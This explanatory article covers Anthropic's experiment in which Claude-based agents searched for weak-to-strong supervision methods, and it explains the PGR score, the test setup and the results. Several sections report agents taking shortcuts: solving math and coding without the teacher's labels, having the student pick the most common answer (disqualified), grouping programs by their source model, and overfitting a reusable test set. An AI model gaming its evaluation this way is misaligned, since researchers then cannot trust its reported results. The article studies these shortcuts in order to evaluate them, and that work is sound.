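# AI agents searching for weak-to-strong supervision methods: the scores they reached, the shortcuts they took and whether the gains carried over

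## What weak-to-strong supervision is and how its score is calculated

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a more capable AI model with labels or judgments that come only from a less capable one. Researchers study it because people may have to supervise models more capable than they are. Developers steer today's language models largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. A rater judging a million lines of a model's code may be unable to tell whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run, and will sometimes approve bad code and reject good code. Training on such ratings could teach the model to reproduce the raters' mistakes. It could also produce a model better than its raters, if their flawed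 ratings are enough to point it toward a task it already has the ability to do well.

Nobody can test this directly on models that surpass people in every area, because grading the test would require correct answers that people do not have. Researchers instead use a small model in place of the human rater and a large model in place of the superhuman one. They choose a task whose correct answers they know but withhold from the large model during training.

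In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this stand-in problem to teams of AI agents built on Anthropic's language model Claude. They reported a score of 0.97, compared with the 0.23 that two of them had reached by hand. The score has some odd properties, so how impressive this result is depends on what the score measures.

### Teacher, student and ceiling

The score comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study by a team at OpenAI that first circulated in 2023. Their procedure has three steps. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, which makes it the weak teacher, and have it label a fresh batch of examples. They then fine-tune a larger model on the teacher's labels, errors included; this is the strong student. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels.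 The accuracy of that copy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done with perfect supervision. All three models take the same test, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) compares their results:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the test items right, the student gets 65% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has closed 5 points of the 20-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 5/20 = 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

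A student with a higher PGR can be less accurate than one with a lower PGR. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to teach two stronger vision models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 0.42. PGR measures how much of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's ceiling was closed by training, so it can be used to compare methods only when the teacher, student and test stay the same.

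The score is negative when the student ends up worse than its teacher, which can happen when training on bad labels damages abilities the student already had. It exceeds 1 when the student beats the ceiling, which is possible because the ceiling is only the result of one particular way of training the large model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 teacher–student pairs on 15 language tasks. On average the teachers scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. The students correctly answered about 42% of the items that the teachers got right and the ceiling models got wrong. Some of that is probably luck, since two training runs of one model rarely err on exactly the same items. A student that correctly answered every item that either its teacher or the ceiling model got right would average 89.2%, for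 a PGR of about 1.4.

The formula fails when the teacher scores above the ceiling, because the denominator becomes negative and a worse student gets a higher score. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases.

### Why a small gap makes the score noisy

Every accuracy in the formula is an estimate from a limited number of test items. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n) (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). For a student at 65% on 1,000 items, this is about 1.5 percentage points.

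PGR divides that error by the gap, so a smaller gap magnifies it more. With the example's 20-point gap, an error of 1.5 points in accuracy becomes 0.075 in PGR, and the 95% confidence interval around the score of 0.25 is roughly 0.10 to 0.40. With a gap of only 5 points, the same error becomes 0.30 in PGR, and the 95% interval is wider than the full range from 0 to 1. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a corresponding PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042, which implies a gap of about 21 points.

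These figures somewhat understate the score's uncertainty, because they treat the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling as exactly known. If the teacher's 60% and the student's 65% are treated as results from separate tests, the standard error of the 5-point difference is about 2.2 points. Miller recommends comparing two models item by item on the same questions. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so part of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the error falls back to about 1.5 points. Variation between training runs adds uncertainty that these estimates don't include, since two students that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) will not get the same score.

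### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested many teacher-student pairs on three kinds of task, using pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The first kind was 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, science and sentiment. They turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions, trained the teacher on one half and had it label the other half for the student. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best next move. The third was reward modeling, the part of RLHF in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. They used the data behind ChatGPT for this task.

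Students fine-tuned only on their teachers' labels, with no special method, nearly always beat their teachers. The share of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task. On the language datasets, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of it. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. On reward modeling, it was usually around 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. The reward modeling result is discouraging because that task is the closest to what developers do when they align a chatbot.

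Their best-known improvement is the confidence loss. Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes the student whenever it departs from the teacher's label, including when the label is wrong. The confidence loss splits the training target in two:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, teacher's label) + α · CE(student, student's own hardened answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's predicted probabilities move away from the target. The hardened answer is the student's current prediction, rounded to yes or no. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. A student that strongly favors "yes" on an item is therefore penalized less for keeping that answer when the teacher's label is "no". With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25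 to nearly 0.80. For small students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

No single method worked on every task. Bootstrapping, in which a small model teaches a slightly larger one, which then teaches a still larger one, improved results on chess. Reward modeling improved by 0.1 to 0.2 when the student first trained on the raw conversations without ratings. In preliminary trials, many standard remedies for bad labels did no better than plain fine-tuning, including stronger regularization, rephrased inputs and loss functions designed for noisy data.

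Goel and colleagues later proposed a partial explanation for the differences between tasks. They measured how similar the teacher's mistakes were to the untrained student's, and found that students gained most where the mistakes differed most (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. After controlling for them, it weakens to −0.35 but remains statistically significant. The choice of models alone can therefore make weak-to-strong training look easy or hard.

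### How far the analogy with human oversight holds

A small model differs from a human rater in ways that could make the results too hopeful, and Burns and colleagues discuss two of them. One is how easily a student can imitate them. The larger students were bad at copying the teacher's errors, worse than the smaller students, and this raises PGR because a student that copied its teacher perfectly would score 0. Future models that have read enormous amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human rater would say. To test the effect of easy imitation, the team added the teacher's verdict to the text of every question. Average PGR under plain fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, which had looked like a near-solution, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, so that method's success had depended almost entirely on the student's difficulty in imitating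 its teacher.

PGR depends on the kind of errors in the labels as well as their number. The same study built several sets of labels with equal accuracy but different mistakes, and PGR varied widely among them. Random mistakes did little harm because they have no pattern for the student to learn. Systematic mistakes, such as wrong labels on all the longest questions, were easy to learn. Human errors are surely systematic in part, but nobody has shown that they resemble those of a small language model.

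The other worry is that the student's pretraining data may have already covered the task. Those data contain many science quizzes and discussions of them, so the teacher's labels may do little more than elicit a format the student has already learned. For the largest models in the study, a prompt with five correctly labeled examples often did about as well as fine-tuning. Abilities beyond the human level would not appear in the training data in this way and might be harder to elicit. The AlexNet experiment partly eases this worry, because the vision students were pretrained without labeled images and still recovered between 40% and 60% of the gap.

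### A search by hand

In 2024 the interpretability team at the research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as teacher and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as student. They computed PGR from ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. They excluded four of the 25 datasets because teacher, student and ceiling all scored close to perfect, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its teacher on all of the other 21.

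EleutherAI then tried to widen the margin. The team ran two rounds of using the trained student to relabel its own training data and training a fresh copy on the result. They also tried three alternative loss functions. Finally, they fitted probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and used them to replace the student, correct the teacher's labels or discard the 10% of labels that looked most suspect. Almost all of these changes either made no difference or made the results worse. Only the confidence loss showed some promise. It beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). EleutherAI concluded that plain fine-tuning might already elicit nearly everything the student knew about these tasks, but warned that larger models could behave differently.

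That conclusion now looks too pessimistic as a general rule. Filtering the teacher's labels did not help EleutherAI, but it works well in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026). There, a small network is trained to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether a given label is correct, and only the labels it rates highest are kept. On general-knowledge questions, the resulting students were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on correct labels in five of eight settings, and significantly better in one. However, training the small network requires correct labels from a related dataset, so the weak teacher is not the only source of supervision.

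### Why the score suits automated search, and what it leaves out

This kind of search is slow for people but easy to automate, because a computer can score each attempt from the student's answers without anyone judging whether the underlying idea was good. An agent can change a method, check the score, keep the change if the score rose, and repeat until the budget runs out. Wen and colleagues call such tasks "outcome-gradable" and point out that most alignment research is not like this. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives the single objective measure as the reason for choosing the problem.

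PGR doesn't show whether the student learned anything from the teacher, because the formula uses the student's final accuracy regardless of how the student reached it. In results from Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the teacher, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2, scored 43.1% on general-knowledge questions. The student, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2, scored 73.8% before it had seen any labels. They therefore measure recovery from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the teacher's. The PGR column below applies the usual formula to the same accuracies.

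| 13-billion-parameter student | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery from the untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.8% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Randomly chosen teacher labels | 74.7% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Teacher labels that the trust function selected | 80.9% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Correct labels (the ceiling) | 81.2% | 1 | 1 |

If an untrained student has a PGR of 0.81, that score comes from ability it already had, not from its teacher. To judge how much a training method contributed to a high PGR, we therefore need to know what the same student scores without it. This comparison matters even more in the Anthropic work, which had looser rules than the original experiments. Burns and colleagues studied generalization, meaning how far a student goes beyond the labels it trains on. Wen and colleagues accept any way of eliciting the strong model's abilities, with or without generalization, so they use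 the term weak-to-strong supervision. Some of these methods rely very little on the teacher. In one case that Anthropic detected and disqualified, an agent working on math problems ignored the teacher and had the student pick the most common answer.

PGR also needs correct labels, first to train the ceiling model and then to score the test. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that these labels would not exist in the situation they care about, where models do work that people cannot evaluate. They also used correct labels to compare methods during development, and as a precaution kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process. A lab supervising a superhuman model could not calculate PGR. It would have to pick a method by its record on tasks with known answers and hope that the record carried over to tasks without them. EleutherAI similarly notes that confirming a student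 has generalized in the right direction takes a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

If a lab has a few correct labels, it could also train the strong model directly on them, without the weak teacher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, adds a second measure for this choice, the outperforming ratio. This is the error of a strong model trained on the few correct labels divided by the error of the student trained by the weak teacher. When the ratio is below 1, training directly on the correct labels gives the better model and uses less computation, even if the PGR is high.

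## Setting up the task: models, datasets, baselines and the scoring server

Wen and colleagues built the agents' task from a teacher and a student model, data with known answers, existing methods to beat, and a server that returned a PGR for each attempt. Two of the five authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had also worked on the OpenAI study that introduced PGR. Anthropic released the code and data with the results in April 2026, so outsiders can inspect the setup and rerun it.

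### The model pair

The teacher is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about 0.5 billion parameters, and the student is Qwen3-4B-Base, with about 4 billion. Both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic gives three reasons for choosing this pair. The student can do much better than the teacher, which leaves a gap to recover. The teacher beats random guessing on all the tasks, so its labels carry some information. Both models are also small enough that each fine-tuning run takes less than two hours.

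The teacher has been fine-tuned to act as an assistant, but the student is a base model, which has only been pretrained. Some of the gap might therefore close once the student learns the format of the task, even from poor labels.

Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, mostly failed with these small models. They think both might work with more capable ones.

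### Three testbeds with yes-or-no answers

Each testbed asks the model for a binary judgment:

| Testbed | What the model judges | Training data and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Math verification | Whether a solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
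| Coding verification | Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The HelpSteer datasets contain chatbot replies with human ratings. RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are reward-model benchmarks designed to be difficult. DAPO-Math-17K contains about 17,000 math problems, AIME is an American high-school math contest, and TACO contains programming-contest problems sorted by difficulty.

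The data for each testbed have four parts: a training set for the teacher, a training set for the student, an in-distribution test set and an out-of-distribution test set. Every PGR in the study comes from test data.

The out-of-distribution test is less demanding in coding than in chat and math. The chat and math test items come from different sources than the training data, while the coding items come from the same source, TACO, and are only harder. A trick that depends on how TACO's problems or their solutions were produced could therefore work on both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution coding tests. The math test is limited by its small number of problems. AIME consists of two 15-question exams a year, so two years supply only 60 problems. Including more solutions to each problem adds test items, but solutions to the same problem are not independent, so the score will be noisier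 than the number of items suggests.

Wen and colleagues report PGRs but not the number of test items or the accuracies of the teacher and the ceiling model, so it is hard to convert a PGR into correct answers. Because the tasks are binary, guessing gets 50% when the labels are balanced. If the teacher beats guessing, the gap between it and the ceiling model is less than 50 points, and a PGR of 0.23 is a gain of less than 11.5 points. If the gap were 20 points, the gain would be 4.6. Readers can work out the actual numbers from the release, which includes the labeled data and stored results for the baselines.

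### Removing the easy patterns

A dataset can contain patterns that let a model predict the label without judging the item. Suppose 80% of the programs for easy problems are correct and 20% of those for hard problems are. A model that answers "correct" for every easy problem and "incorrect" for every hard one gets 80% without reading any code. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues balanced the labels within each difficulty level of the coding data, so that guessing from difficulty alone gets 50%.

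They also took the programs from several language models, because a single model's style could have influenced the student's judgments. This helped less than they had hoped, since an agent later worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them.

Memorization was another concern, since a student that had seen a problem and its answer during pretraining could answer correctly without the teacher. Wen and colleagues say they made sure that memorized data were not enough to solve the testbeds, but do not explain how. The risk looks greatest for AIME 2024, whose problems and answers had been online for more than a year when Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025.

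### The baselines

For comparison, Wen and colleagues tuned four training methods from earlier papers and added a fifth baseline that involves no training.

The simplest method is to train the student on all the weak labels, as Burns and colleagues did in their plain fine-tuning. The five baselines don't include their confidence loss, but it might not have helped much here. It worked best when the student was far stronger than the teacher, and this student is only eight times the teacher's size.

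Training on confident weak labels adds a filter. The teacher gives a probability with each label, and the student trains only on the labels the teacher was most sure of. Two papers give reason to try this. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) found that some weak labels harm the student. Afzali, Jeon and Brbic (2026) used a weak model to label chat preferences, and training on only its most confident labels worked substantially better than training on the full set of human labels. However, filtering leaves the student with fewer examples, and perhaps mostly easy ones.

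Unsupervised elicitation does without the teacher's labels, and the student trains on labels it produced itself. The idea comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a paper with the same first author as the agent study. Their algorithm looks for a set of labels that the model finds coherent, using this score:

score = α · (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

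The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, as it could if the labels all reflected one concept, such as mathematical correctness. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as correct. Without it, the algorithm could get a high score by giving every item the same label. The weight α balances the two terms.

The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, has the model label it given the labels so far, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the label, but less often when the drop is large or the search is far along. The model then trains on the finished set.

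This worked well in the original paper. On grade-school math, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.0% after training on its own labels, compared with 78.1% with correct ones. On chat preferences, a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% with human labels. But the method can only bring out concepts the model already has. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues made up an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

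The agent study uses a simpler version. According to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the released code, the main experiments left out the variant that puts examples in the prompt because the original algorithm relies on in-context learning and Qwen3-4B-Base is poor at it. The baseline takes its labels from zero-shot predictions, the student's answers to a prompt with no examples. In the 2025 experiments, zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing, and searches that started from zero-shot labels often got stuck on poor labels. A low score for this baseline is therefore weak evidence against unsupervised elicitation in general.

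In critic training, the student writes a critique of each item to help the teacher judge it. Reinforcement learning trains the student to write critiques that are more useful to the teacher. This is difficult for both models, since a 4-billion-parameter student has to write a good critique and a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher has to make use of it.

The last baseline is zero-shot prompting, which leaves the student untrained. Wen and colleagues used a heavily optimized prompt that Anthropic had developed to make its own base models behave like assistants. This baseline measures how much of the gap the student closes without supervision. The student's zero-shot answers are much weaker on coding than on math.

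### What the baselines scored

Most baselines reach a PGR of only about 0.2. Anthropic's human result, 0.23, is the best baseline score on chat preference, measured on a test set that combines in-distribution and out-of-distribution items. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning the four training methods to reach it. The score probably came from training on weak labels, the method of Burns and colleagues, because Wen and colleagues use the same mark in their charts for that method and for the strongest human baseline. The best coding baseline seems to be about as good, since Anthropic describes a later coding score of 0.47 as double the human one.

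These figures cover a few existing methods on one pair of small models. They do not show how far people could get by inventing new methods, as the agents were free to do.

### The scoring server

Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels for the training and test data from each agent's sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which it ran its experiments, and kept them on a separate server. To test a method, an agent trained a student, had it predict an answer for every test item and sent the predictions to the server, which compared them with the correct labels and returned a PGR.

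According to Edge's *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research*, another summary of the code, the release includes the teacher's stored predictions, which new methods can use directly. The agents therefore do not have to rebuild the teacher each time. Training also uses LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and keeps the compute for each run low.

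People who rerun the experiment can run an agent as an ordinary process on their own computer, in an isolated container on that computer, or on rented cloud machines. The first option is handy for debugging, but SourcePulse warns that it may give the agent access to the correct labels. A high PGR from such a run would therefore be weak evidence that the agent had found a good method.

### How a test set becomes a validation set

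The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Machine learning researchers normally use a validation set to compare versions of a method and choose the best, then measure that version once on a separate test set. The final score is a fair estimate because nobody used the test items to make the choice. If an agent scores hundreds of versions on the test set and keeps the best one, the test set has become a validation set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this happened in their setup.

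The best of many scores tends to be too high even if nobody cheats. Suppose an agent tries 100 equally good methods on a test of 1,000 items with a gap of 20 points. The standard error of each PGR is then about 0.075. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner would look about 0.19 better than it is. In practice, all the methods are tested on the same items, so their errors tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess shrinks to about 0.13. It would disappear if the winner were tested on new items.

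Under these assumptions, luck could explain a noticeable part of an improvement but not a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. The assumptions may be too optimistic, because besides choosing the highest-scoring method, an agent builds its next method on the last one that scored well and can use the returned scores to work out the labels of particular items.

Wen and colleagues decided against limiting submissions because only a very tight limit, roughly 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of search, made a difference. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully and found the same shortcuts.

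The organizers of the Virtual Cell Challenge 2026, a biology modeling competition, set stricter scoring rules. Teams could make two submissions a day to a hidden validation grader, and a separate test grader scored each team's final entry once, after the challenge closed. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that entered the competition and ran for a month. The system raised its validation score from 0.1041 to 0.2342, and its final entry placed in the top 8.4% on validation and the top 12.6% on the test. The two rankings included different numbers of teams, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure overfitting, but the test score did come from data that wasn't used in the search. The 0.97 on chat preference was not checked on fresh chat data in this way.

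### Why the agents searched only on chat

Wen and colleagues had planned for shortcuts on all three testbeds, but the agents still found several ways to solve math and coding without using the teacher's labels or the student's own abilities. The researchers therefore ran the search on chat preference alone and used the other two testbeds to check whether the resulting methods worked elsewhere. Chat is harder to game because an agent cannot settle by calculation which of two replies a person would prefer, whereas it can run a program to see if it works or compare many answers to a math problem.

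Chat preference is also the testbed most like reward modeling, where Burns and colleagues almost never got above 0.2 with plain fine-tuning. So a human-tuned score of 0.23 is about what one would expect from existing methods.

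## Running the agents and reading their scores

To beat that score, Wen and colleagues ran nine AI agents in parallel on the chat testbed. Each was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 that could propose ideas, run experiments and revise its methods on its own. Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers (AARs).

### How the agents worked

Each agent had its own sandbox, with working code for the baselines and helper functions for training and running models. It could send predictions to the scoring server, read and write posts on a forum that all nine agents shared, and exchange code through a common storage system. Wen and colleagues kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident.

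The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction. Anthropic mentions using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and reweighting the training data. Clark, in *Import AI 454*, a newsletter issue about the study, quotes another, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". The agents then chose their own ideas and experiments.

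A typical cycle started with a hypothesis. Suppose an agent suspects that the teacher's labels are more reliable on items where the untrained student agrees with them. It has no correct labels, so it can't check this directly. But it can train one student on a small sample of those items and another on a random sample of the same size, then submit both sets of predictions. If the first student scores no higher, the agent can drop the idea without a full training run. If it scores higher, the agent trains on the full data, tunes the settings and removes parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. Then it posts the finding and uploads the code for the other agents to build on.

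### The result and its cost

After five days, the best method had a PGR of 0.97 on chat preference. The agents had worked for 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each. Computing and Claude usage cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Besides the winning method, Wen and colleagues describe five others from the agents, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. Even the lowest is far above the human-tuned score of 0.23, so the agents' lead doesn't depend on one lucky run. However, all six scores come from the test set that the agents used during the search, so they could all be too high.

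### Vague directions or none

Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without assigned directions. This team improved more slowly and finished with a lower PGR. Anthropic puts its score at almost three times the human baseline, or just under 0.69. Giving each agent a short, vague instruction was therefore associated with a PGR almost 0.3 higher.

The researchers' explanation is that agents without directions all settle on similar ideas. To measure this, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training, data filtering, loss functions and curriculum (the order in which the student sees its examples). At each step, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the active agents were working on:

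H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If all nine agents are in the same family, the entropy is 0 bits. If they are in nine different families, it is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. With five agents on self-training, two on ensembles and two on data filtering, it is about 1.4 bits. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team as the agents concentrated in a few families, especially self-training, while the directed team stayed more diverse.

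Some of that difference is by design, because agents with nine different directions will start out in different families. The fact that they stayed spread out is more informative, since they could read one another's results and might all have switched to the leading method. But this compares only one team with one other team. The published 90% confidence bands for entropy come from resampling individual agents, and agents that share findings are not independent, so another pair of teams could differ by more than the bands suggest.

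Later work gives reason to doubt that diversity always helps. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five agents built on the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken beliefs). The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result was closed by training. Across the ten problems, teams that explored more widely did not score higher, and diversity stayed flat or fell slightly while scores rose. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

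Chen and colleagues also tried starting the agents from ideas by experienced safety researchers, but this didn't help, even when each of the five agents got a different idea. These ideas were specific proposals, whereas Wen and colleagues gave their agents only vague directions. The later teams of agents also began with a shared literature survey, which may have supplied some of the variety that the earlier undirected team lacked.

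Early agreement can also be harmless if the agents agree on a good approach. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents researching how to train a base model converged early on one recipe and still brought the model to the level of its developer's instruction-tuned release. Vague directions probably helped Opus 4.6 on the chat task, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that more diverse teams generally do better.

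### Did the methods just get more complicated?

An agent that keeps whatever raises its score might end up combining dozens of tricks into a method that is hard to reuse and probably overfitted to one dataset. Wen and colleagues therefore tracked the complexity of the agents' methods using a rating by Claude, the number of lines of code and the number of lines of pseudocode.

Complexity and PGR rose together at first, but later PGR kept rising while complexity barely changed. The agents usually tested which components mattered and removed most of those that didn't. So the later gains did not come from adding components, but this doesn't rule out overfitting. Better ideas could raise PGR without adding code, but so could finer tuning to the test set or picking a lucky random seed.

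In the follow-up study, the methods grew more complex throughout the search on all ten problems. More complex methods tended to score higher, but mostly because both complexity and scores rose over time. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship weakened or reversed among methods from the same stage of a run.

### What helped during development

Wen and colleagues drew several lessons from trial runs before the main experiment. They say the patterns were consistent but that they did not validate them at full scale. They also give no scores, so the lessons are better treated as practical advice than measured results.

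The first concerns fixed workflows. In one version, every agent had to propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run a quick check, train in full, analyze the results and start again. These agents did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, an agent following the fixed steps still had to go through planning and into full training. Agents without a workflow tested the assumption first with a small experiment.

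Writing the ideas in advance worked badly too. When Claude generated a large pool of specific ideas before the search, many were variations on a few themes such as self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this repetition but didn't eliminate it. Many ideas that sounded reasonable also failed in practice, and agents committed to them kept using compute on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have switched to something else.

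The team also compared the agents' judgment with evolutionary search, in which a program selects and mutates ideas according to their scores. Evolutionary search can keep the ideas diverse, but it uses only the final PGR. If a sound method fails because too high a learning rate makes training unstable, an evolutionary program may abandon the whole direction because of the low score, while an agent can read the training logs, lower the learning rate and try again.

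*FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, partly supports this preference. A simple greedy agent had an average improvement of 0.192, almost the same as the 0.193 of the most elaborate tree search. OpenEvolve, an evolutionary system, maintained a diverse population but never searched far from the baseline. It ranked in the middle, above two other agents, so evolutionary search was not the worst choice.

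Wen and colleagues tried three ways for agents to share findings: a database with keyword search, a remote search tool for agents, and a full copy of all findings in every sandbox. The full copy worked best. Agents still typed short, keyword-like queries into the remote tool, but with local files they could browse and find results they wouldn't have known to look for.

Chen and colleagues more directly tested the value of sharing by removing the forum from their sycophancy runs, which lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. Removing the literature survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, while cutting off internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was run only once, so these results are only suggestive.

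### Is 0.97 against 0.23 a fair comparison?

Wen and colleagues say their agents "outperform human researchers", but the people and the agents had different jobs. The human researchers were two authors who only tuned published methods, while the agents started with code for those methods and were free to invent new ones.

The agents also had much more working time. They worked 800 hours in total, while the two authors worked 112 if they each put in eight hours a day for seven days. At $150 an hour, the rate that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers in the follow-up, 112 hours would cost $16,800, not counting computing. On that estimate, the agents got a far higher score for a similar amount of money.

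The agents also had many more chances to improve their score, because they could try far more variations than two people could in a week. Each training run took under two hours and submissions were unlimited, so 800 hours left room for more than 400 scored attempts, even if each agent trained only one student at a time and did nothing else.

The 0.74 difference in PGR therefore combines the benefit of new methods with that of more time and more attempts, plus whatever the agents gained by overfitting to the test set. It shows that agents could, in days and with very little guidance, reach far higher scores on this task than Wen and colleagues got from existing methods. Testing whether people would have done worse with the same freedom, time and scoring would have required a human team that also invented new methods, and a fresh test set for both sides.

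The follow-up study makes a somewhat fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave each up to eight hours to develop a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to surpass it.

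But the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero once Chen and colleagues excluded ideas that damaged the model's general abilities. A researcher who saw that result would normally fix the idea and try again. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods and people refining those methods.

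### Other agent searches

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no other published run in which agents optimized PGR. One could have gone unnoticed in a model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) or in work that uses the released code. The 0.97 comes from one team of agents working with one pair of models, and no independent group seems to have published a replication.

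Related projects, including the work by Chen and colleagues, use other scores. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore safe behavior in a version of Gemma 4 12B that no longer refused harmful requests. The agent could test its work on 338 development questions any number of times, but it took a separate test of 337 questions only after committing to a final candidate. The same arrangement would have made the 0.97 easier to interpret, because the final score would have come from questions not used in the search.

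### Can many experiments replace research taste?

One objection to automated research is that AI models don't have enough "taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic answers that volume may make up for this. If experiments are cheap, agents can try so many ideas that they find the ones a researcher with excellent taste would have chosen, along with some that work but that the researcher would have given up on. Wen and colleagues say that many directions they had expected to fail worked for the agents.

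They also question how much taste matters if methods are judged by their results. For instance, estimating the probability that each of the teacher's labels is correct may sound elegant, but simple self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs, might work better. If agents can settle such questions by trying both, the main difficulty shifts from finding good ideas to building evaluations that can be trusted to identify the better method.

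The best reply is that producing more results helps only when something can sort the good ones from the bad, and in this study people had already done that work. They chose the problem, built the scoring system, wrote the starting directions and disqualified cheating entries. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, acknowledges that people chose the problem and the scoring, and calls setting the direction the only meaningful human role in the project. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, likewise says the real question is when AI systems will be able to propose good directions themselves.

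This matters most for research without a clear score. The blog post *Tell your favorite AI to implement everything that looks doable* argues that taste may not be strictly necessary for improving benchmark results but is critical for conceptual safety research. An AI that has run thousands of experiments in such research must still work out which results deserve a person's attention and explain why clearly enough for the person to check, a job that grows with the number of experiments.

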